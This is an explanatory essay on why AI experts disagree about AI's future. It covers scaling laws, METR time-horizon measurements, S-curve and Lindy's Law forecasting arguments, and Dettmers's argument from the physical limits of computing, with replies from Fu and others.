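# Why AI Experts Disagree About Where AI Is Heading

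## What the experts are arguing about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since about 2020, most of its progress has come from large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Experts disagree about what comes next. Some expect AI to outdo human experts at nearly all office work within a year or two. Others expect progress to run into physical limits or the limits of current training methods. Still others think "superintelligence" is too muddled an idea to forecast.

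Ignorance of the technology does not explain the split. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the firmest sceptics, and he builds AI systems that write software. Working from his dictation, an AI model produced more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). He disclosed this a month later in a post urging others to learn to use the same tools.

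Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same study. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up research at a leading AI company. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the study was the biggest single reason they now expected AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares many of their worries, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of that somewhat below half. The data scientist Ben Lorica thought the study's central finding was significant, but in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) he warned that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide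 to messier work.

### Five positions

Dettmers argues from the physics of computing that equal steps of progress need ever larger multiples of resources, and that computer chips no longer improve fast enough to supply them. In December 2025 he said the strategy of building ever larger models had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks that a new method of learning has to come first. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope much less well with tasks unlike the ones they trained on. He believes people are proof that a better method exists, and that using it would lead to far more capable systems.

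Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that helped make modern AI possible. He regards general intelligence as an illusion. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot conceive of the problems they are unable to think about. He also considers language models a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to found AMI, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict how a physical situation will change.

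In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform society and still be a "normal" technology. They contrast this view with the tendency to treat AI like a separate species, and they think superintelligence is the wrong frame. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organizations.

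The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, expects AI progress to continue from current systems and speed up. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that predicted effects larger than those of the Industrial Revolution within a decade. The group's forecasts extend trends in existing systems and add the effect of AI taking over AI research, so they do not depend on the new method that Sutskever and LeCun think is necessary.

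### How developers make a present-day model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training, and the first and broadest stage is pre-training. They feed the network a huge body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people reason, since all of these help it predict the next word. Sutskever values pre-training for its breadth, because developers include everything and don't have to decide which data to use.

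Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, when the model tries to solve problems and receives a score for each attempt. In Sutskever's account, the model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before it offers a solution. A grader marks the solution, and the training program uses that one mark to make every step more or less likely in future. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until the end of the attempt. The method works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but much less well for tasks without a clear right answer. Developers also have to choose which problems the model practises on, and Sutskever suspects that they often choose, without quite meaning to, problems that resemble the public tests on which the model will later be judged. If he is right, test scores overstate how useful a model will be on other tasks.

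After training, a model can still do better on a hard question if it uses more computation to answer it. It can write out its working at length, correcting errors and trying new approaches before it answers. A developer can also have it make many attempts and keep the best. None of this changes the model's parameters, so it does not retain what it worked out. Sutskever thinks the ability to keep learning on the job, as people do, is one of the things present systems lack. Researchers call this continual learning.

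The last ingredient is ordinary software that turns a model into an agent. The software repeatedly takes a command from the model, runs it and returns the result. According to Dettmers, an agent fixing a reported bug reads the report and searches the program for the code involved. It then writes a repair and a short script that reproduces the fault, and keeps editing until the script runs without an error.

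How well this works depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model. Dettmers began with a small model that solved about 0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, and raised its score without changing the number of parameters. The model kept miscopying function names, so he added a step that matched each garbled name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands always ended with the proper closing mark brought it to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, close to what the much stronger GPT-4o scored with the software of the time.

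By December 2026 agents of this kind write software and work through long technical tasks with little supervision, and models solve hard problems in mathematics. LeCun, who is no admirer of the method, grants that it is strong in both programming and mathematics, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AI also speeds up AI research. Lorica reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to, with AI assistance tentatively accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI has more difficulty with the physical world. LeCun pointed out in October that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, while a teenager learns to drive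 in hours.

### Scaling, AGI and superintelligence

Scaling means improving AI by using more computation ("compute"), more data and larger models, with much the same method. It became the industry's main strategy because its results were predictable. In pre-training, the model's average error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, roughly of the form $L = aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is the part of the error that training can remove, $C$ is compute, and $a$ and $b$ are measured constants. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts this error by 11%, and the next 11% cut takes ten times as much again. Both optimists and pessimists can cite this curve. It predicts that more compute will keep helping, which is why companies were willing to spend so much, but Dettmers starts from the fact that each further step requires multiplying the compute.

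The meaning of "scaling" has also become less clear. Companies now use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever doubts that "scaling" is still the right name for that. So a researcher who says scaling is over may mean only that pre-training is running short of new text.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Sutskever traces the term to critics who called older programs "narrow" because they could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else, and who wanted general AI instead. Definitions differ on how many tasks AGI must handle and whether they include physical ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain that matters.

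### Four questions in one debate

People arguing about where AI is heading usually mix together four questions: how fast capabilities are growing, whether the current method is enough, whether the end point is well defined, and what deserves attention now. They often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

METR's doubling shows how quickly one company's models are improving on a certain kind of task, but even a high rate does not show where the growth will end. After his interview with Patel, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Fast progress in 2026 therefore does not refute him, though it is strong evidence against the prediction that progress would have plateaued by now.

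Whether the present method is enough depends on the goal, and experts disagree about the goal too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to Fortune (2026), he and LeCun both said there that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Yet a month earlier they had argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun had called the concept "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

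Much apparent disagreement over dates arises because people are predicting different events. Mowshowitz notes that when people speak of their "timelines", some mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, some the time until it changes the physical world, and some the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid this confusion by defining milestones by the choices a company would make and the jobs AI could do. Roughly, they say a "superhuman AI researcher" has arrived when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They give a later milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

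Dettmers, by contrast, counts a system as AGI only if it can also do economically useful physical work. By that definition, AI could automate every office job in 2027 and still not be AGI. He would then be correct that AGI had not arrived, even though he had badly underestimated how much AI could still improve.

What deserves attention now depends partly on values, so a forecast alone cannot settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open that their statement that AI is normal technology is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader could accept the prescription, which favours making society resilient to many kinds of harm, and still think the prediction is wrong. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or deliberately slow the development of the most advanced systems. Mowshowitz thinks their central forecast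 for 2027 is somewhat too fast, but he also says the world needs more time, because a danger does not have to be more likely than not to deserve preparation. According to the headline of Forlini (2026), LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction.

A person can give answers to these questions that seem contradictory at first. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists because he thinks human minds are specialized too, and he likes to point out how bad they are at chess. This view still allows for machines to overtake people, since a machine might beat people at everything they care about and be just as specialized, in his sense, as they are. He has also argued that people would stay in charge even if AI became far more capable than they are. That argument is about control and doesn't depend on the concept of general intelligence.

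Sutskever says that "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning. This is compatible with his company's goal of building superintelligence, odd as the combination seems, because he is aiming for a system that could learn to do any job, much as a bright fifteen-year-old might, but would not know how to do them all when released.

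## What it would mean for AI progress to slow down

Dettmers expects AI progress to slow down soon and the AI Futures Project expects it to speed up, but "progress" can mean at least three things. It can mean how much compute, data and money companies put into AI each year. It can mean how much capability they get from each unit of those inputs, which depends on how good their methods are. Or it can mean how much better this year's best systems are than last year's. People who ask whether AI is slowing down usually want to know how fast the best systems are improving, but much of the evidence they hear is about inputs.

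A shortage of one input does not necessarily slow progress in AI capabilities. A company that runs out of new text for pre-training may find that reinforcement learning works better than expected. A company can also triple its spending and see little improvement in its models.

### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

In the power law $L = aC^{-b}$, $L$ is the removable part of a model's error (or "loss") and $C$ is compute. To halve $L$, compute has to grow by a factor $k$ such that $k^{-b} = 1/2$, which gives $k = 2^{1/b}$. OpenAI researchers measured $b$ at about 0.05 in 2020, so $k$ is $2^{20}$, or roughly a million. This factor depends heavily on $b$. If $b$ were 0.1, it would be only about a thousand, so the million figure describes the models of 2020 and may not apply to other models.

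Taking logarithms gives $\ln L = \ln a - b \ln C$, so each equal addition of compute lowers the loss by a smaller percentage than the one before. With $b$ at 0.05, going from one unit of compute to two cuts the loss by 3.4%, but going from ten units to eleven cuts it by only 0.5%. To keep the loss falling by the same percentage every year, a developer therefore has to increase its compute exponentially, multiplying it by the same factor every year.

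The same formula shows what happens when input growth slows. Suppose compute growth drops from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, about the pace at which new AI computing capacity has grown since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The logarithm of compute then grows about half as fast, because $\ln 2.5 / \ln 6$ is 0.51, and the loss falls by 4.5% a year instead of 8.6%. The loss keeps falling as long as compute keeps multiplying, though anyone used to the old pace might well call the slowdown a wall.

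Better methods work like extra compute. If a new technique reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a developer that keeps its old compute budget gains as much as if it had tripled that budget. So a slowdown in chips or spending doesn't necessarily slow capability gains by the same amount.

### Loss and ability can part ways

Models can become far more useful while their loss barely falls, even though halving the loss takes a million times the compute. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. In those years OpenAI's models went from a chatbot that often got simple programs wrong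 to agents that could write software.

Much of that improvement came after pre-training. Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This loss measures how well the raw model compresses text, which helps researchers forecast how strong that model will be before any further training.

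After February 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast. This apparent acceleration may only reflect one input, pre-training, stalling at one company and then catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, only that any alternative has to improve on it.

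Two broad indexes of capability show no such jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized in December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that OpenAI had progressed slowly for three years and then jumped ahead, and would miss most of what its customers noticed.

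### The S-curve argument

A common argument that AI progress will soon slow doesn't depend on details about AI. Nothing can grow exponentially forever, so every exponential curve must eventually flatten into an S-curve, or sigmoid. The standard example is an epidemic, which slows as the virus runs out of people to infect.

This is true, and it is also nearly useless for setting a date. The simplest S-curve is

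$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the time of the bend and $r$ sets the speed of growth. Long before the bend, the curve is almost exactly $Ke^{-rt_0}e^{rt}$, a plain exponential. Early data can pin down $r$ and the combination $Ke^{-rt_0}$, but not $K$ and $t_0$ separately. A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the bend later by one doubling time, and get the same early curve. For something that doubles every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher puts the bend only about 40 months later, and the early measurements fit both curves equally well.

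The best-known reply to the argument is Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that all exponentials end. But he objects that the slogan gives no date, and that people tend to assume growth will level off around the time they are analyzing it. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but solar power kept growing at the same rate.

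Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that people can predict a slowdown too early, but not how often they do. But anyone who predicted in the 1960s that world population growth would slow was right, because the growth rate peaked that decade. Alexander himself gives another example of a slowdown, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

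The airspeed record also shows that a long rise can consist of several S-curves, each from a different technology. Knowing that the current technology will level off then doesn't help a forecaster much, because progress can continue if another technology is ready in time. The shape of the current curve contains little information about whether one will be.

### The Wharton curve

One team gave a date for a slowdown using METR's time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as a length of task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

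*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve bends at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper's date of February 9, 2026. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it bends, so the fit implied that horizons would never get much beyond twice their June 2025 level. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which came out that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was somewhere around four hours.

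METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20. By April, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is far above the ceiling, even with a generous allowance for error. Alexander ranked the paper first in what he called the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame".

The paper's curve fit past data with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, and that their curve has more adjustable parameters. They measured errors in units of time, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in units of time give most of the weight to the few longest horizons. Missing a 150-minute horizon by a tenth gives a squared error of 225, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half gives only 4.

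They also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two abilities: what the model learns in its basic training, and what it gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve. Their estimates put the bend for basic ability in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026. Because the abilities multiply, their growth rates add, so the horizon grows more slowly once one ability levels off and stops growing once both do, unless somebody finds a new source of improvement.

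This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 did not refute it. Later evidence fits the model less well. METR updated its chart in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough had arrived. That would be consistent with their model, but it would also show how little the model can predict without a forecast of breakthroughs.

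Their more modest point, that exponential forecasts are fragile, has held up better. They said that showing this was their aim, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point with a later version of the data. Four reasonable models fit that data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The conference version of the Wharton paper makes a stronger claim. Its title is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract repeats that the bend has already passed.

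### How long should a mysterious trend last?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will slow down is to understand what drives it. For people who distrust models of what drives AI progress, he suggests falling back on Lindy's Law, which is to expect a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning is that an observer with no other information has no grounds to think they are at a special point in the trend's life, so they are as likely to be in its first tenth as in its last. If the trend has lasted seven years, it will end within two more only if at least 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander counts the seven years from 2019, the year people usually give for the start of the scaling era.

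In general, if a trend has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

$$1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+s}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent of a Pareto distribution, a standard description of things whose lifetimes vary enormously. Alexander's 22% uses an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2 the answer is 40%, and his wording doesn't settle which is right. He says the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. If "average" means the median, the exponent has to be 1. If it means the ordinary mean, the exponent has to be 2, because with an exponent of 1 the mean is infinite.

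The start date matters at least as much. Alexander mentions 2017 as a possible start. Another possibility is 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared and the pace of progress changed.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years, exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 75% |

In this calculation, an "end" is any change in the trend's shape, as Alexander describes it when explaining the rule. A sudden acceleration would count, so on this rule alone, the chance that AI progress stalls by 2028 must be lower than 22%.

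Critics of the rule object that it suits only certain kinds of process. A 100-year-old won't, on average, live to 200, and nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow a Pareto distribution. Some add that people tend to hear about a trend once it is large, so widespread discussion may be a sign that it is far along. The strongest objection for AI is that we know something about what drives the trend. It has depended on spending that multiplies year after year, which no company can sustain indefinitely.

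Alexander would accept much of this. He writes of the Pareto assumption, "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know". He presents the rule as a default for people who refuse to model AI progress in detail, and asks anyone with a better model to show it. That seems a fair challenge to people who merely repeat the slogan, but the rule isn't very useful for forecasting, because the number it gives ranges from 18% to 75% depending on two arbitrary choices.

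### What the measurements show

By December 2026 neither of the two most widely used measures of AI ability showed a slowdown. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time of time horizons at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. Even if the doubling time had then lengthened to eight months, horizons would still have nearly tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, written in response to that update, predicted that kind of lengthening in 2026 or 2027. Companies had increased reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, but they could not keep up that pace once it became a large part.

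METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. METR also compares the AI with someone like a new hire who doesn't know the project. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

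The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

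METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

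Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam compared this with horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, based on figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. The comparison is a serious warning against using time horizons to predict which jobs AI can do, but the 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. If more than a fifth of real requests fail because they are vague or impossible, an agent can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This bears more directly on whether progress is slowing, but it covers only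 four months.

The other measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Its points have no everyday meaning, unlike hours of human work, but it covers much more than software. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The index rises roughly linearly while time horizons rise exponentially, but both can reflect the same progress. METR treats the log-odds of success as $\alpha - \beta \log_2 t$, where $\alpha$ is the model's ability and $t$ is the length of the task. The log-odds are zero at a 50% success rate, so the horizon at that rate is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. Someone who calls AI progress "only linear" may therefore agree entirely with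 someone who calls it exponential.

The index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, while many others attribute its speedup to the help AI developers now get from AI. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has sped up once, and Anthropic's recent speedup is no reason to expect another.

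## The argument from the physical limits of computing

People who say that every exponential must end seldom say what will end AI's exponential growth, but Dettmers does in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that computers are close to the limit of how efficiently they can move data, that chip designers have used up nearly all their tricks for getting around it, and that AI companies therefore face costs they cannot keep paying. His experience gives the argument some weight, because before he began working on agents he worked on making AI models run on less hardware, and his software library for doing so reached millions of downloads a month.

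He thinks many forecasters treat intelligence as something abstract, and he starts from the premise that "computation is physical". Every calculation happens somewhere on a chip, and the numbers it uses have to be moved there.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip keeps numbers in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel between the two. In a plain wire, resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small stores of fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. A chip's three levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals travel farther. He says memory now fills almost the whole chip. A designer could easily build a chip that did ten billion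 billion operations a second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

To produce each word or piece of a word, a chip running a language model has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory, but it does only about two operations with each one, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100's main memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second, so they finish the 140 billion operations in 0.07 milliseconds and are idle more than 99% of the time.

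Engineers summarise this in a formula:

$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; W \times I)$$

Here $P$ is the chip's top arithmetic speed, $W$ is the number of bytes its memory supplies per second, and $I$ is the number of operations the program performs for each byte. An H100 needs an $I$ of about 590 to reach its top speed, but a single user's conversation has an $I$ of 2.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. If the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for 300 conversations, $I$ rises to about 600. This is why Dettmers says a company needs a lot of customers to run a large model efficiently. The remedy works less well for long conversations, because the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each one. Agents make this worse because their sessions are long. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, these sessions strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have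 to move some of the records to slower memory and pass them between machines.

Moving data limits training less, because each chip works on many words at once and so does more arithmetic with each byte. But thousands of chips then have to exchange their results, which also requires moving data.

### Tricks that work only once

Dettmers says that graphics chips, the kind most AI runs on, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Since then, he says, Nvidia and its rivals have added "one-off features". He lists circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory stacked beside the processor, a unit that moves data in the background, and number formats that use fewer bits. His date is approximate, since Nvidia was already selling some of these features by 2017.

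A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the length halves the data the chip has to store and move, and lets designers fit more multipliers into the same area. To work with only 16 values, engineers divide the parameters into small blocks and give each block its own scale. With a scale of 0.05, a chip can store 0.12, −0.30 and 0.07 as the whole numbers 2, −6 and 1, and read them back as 0.10, −0.30 and 0.05. Rounding makes most parameters slightly wrong, but the model usually works almost as well.

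Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data to a quarter. Two bits would allow only four possible values and one bit only two, and a single bit can't be halved. Dettmers, who worked in this field, says his findings about the best short formats ended up in the hardware of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that he left the field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. He is probably right that this source of gains is nearly used up.

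But his claim is much broader. He also expects the gains from connecting chips more efficiently in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is "close to physically optimal".

### From costly chips to the end of scaling

Dettmers treats the power law for loss as one case of a general rule that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. He attributes this to resources interfering with each other when gathered in one place, and to ideas overlapping in a mature field. Two independent ideas can multiply each other's effect, but a refinement of an existing idea adds only a little. He compares AI with particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled out theories.

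For years, he says, chips improved exponentially, which offset the exponentially growing need for computing power, so companies got linear gains for roughly linear costs. Now that chips have stalled, those gains require exponential costs, which is why he gave scaling only one or two more years. He rejects the idea of a runaway superintelligence on the same grounds.

That argument's account of the past does not fit the figures. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports much slower progress in chips. Dividing 5 by 1.3 suggests that spending on training grew nearly fourfold a year, or somewhat less if companies also trained for longer. AI companies' costs were therefore already growing exponentially while scaling was going well. That weakens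 the claim that something has recently changed, but it makes the worry about money more serious, because better chips never accounted for most of the growth in compute.

Dettmers also argues that AGI has to include physical work, and that robots will have little impact. Data from the physical world are expensive to collect. Factories already use specialised machines that a general-purpose robot could not beat, and he thinks the tasks still unsolved, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, are mostly not worth automating. This is in tension with his own statement that physical tasks make up the largest sector of the economy. If they do, some of the tasks that machines cannot yet do must be worth a great deal. A reader's comment on the essay suggested elder care as an example. This part of the argument is about prices and data, and has little to do with the physics of chips.

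### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, is also in charge of kernels at Together AI. Kernels are the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a calculation. Within a week of Dettmers's essay, Fu published a reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply's two main points about hardware. The best training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do in theory, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Today's models are also a "lagging indicator", because companies trained them on older chips.

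One of the training runs Fu had in mind was Meta's Llama 4. Meta trained the largest version on 32,000 H100 chips using 8-bit numbers and reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip, which the online commenter Vladimir Nesov puts at 20% utilization. The H100's top speed is half as high with 16-bit numbers, so the same 390 trillion would have been 40% utilization. Some of the apparent waste therefore comes from measuring against a theoretical maximum that 8-bit numbers doubled before software could make use of it.

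The even lower figure for running models is roughly what the memory bottleneck would produce. Fu's numbers are compatible with Dettmers's account of the problem, but the two disagree about how far engineers can get around it. Fu has some reason for optimism, because he helped develop FlashAttention, which reorders a central calculation in the transformer so that intermediate results stay in the fast memory near the arithmetic circuits. This made transformers run considerably faster on existing chips.

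Suppose engineers raise utilization in training from 20% to 60%. That is a threefold gain, and they can make it only once. New AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the gain is equivalent to $\ln 3 / \ln 2.5 \approx 1.2$ years of growth.

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, hopes for far more. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. The table shows the effect of each of these gains, and its last column uses the power law with $b$ at 0.05.

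| One-time gain | Factor | Years of growth at 2.5-fold a year | Fall in removable loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilization from 20% to 60% | 3 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 4-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit, at four times the speed | 4 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Utilization from 20% to 100% | 5 | 1.8 | 8% |
| Patel's hundredfold gain | 100 | 5.0 | 21% |

A hundredfold gain requires six or seven doublings that multiply together, but Dettmers argues that gains usually don't multiply because the ideas behind them overlap. One of Patel's own examples also suggests that tailoring a model to one chip can make it harder to run on others. DeepSeek designed parts of its model for one generation of Nvidia chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's chips.

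The gains in the table also overlap. Fu counts 4-bit training as an unused opportunity, while Dettmers counts 4-bit numbers as the last of the one-off features. Both can be right, because a chip can have a feature for some time before companies learn to train with it.

Fu's point about lag has held up well. In December 2025 he said that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had not yet come fully into use. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming online next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang sells the chips and that his wording was ambiguous, but interprets it this way. Astra set records on several difficult tests, though the chips were not the only reason. On one of those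 tests, ARC-AGI 3, it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own surrounding software and 62.7% with the standard software.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. They agreed that AI's impact comes from being useful and spreading through the economy, and that agents were already worth using for serious work if people direct them well. Fu said agents could now help write kernels, which he considers about the hardest kind of programming. If so, agents should also make it easier to use the spare capacity he describes.

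### Whether chips have stopped improving

Others share Dettmers's doubts about chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors a manufacturer can put on a chip for the same price doubles about every two years. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the trend has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

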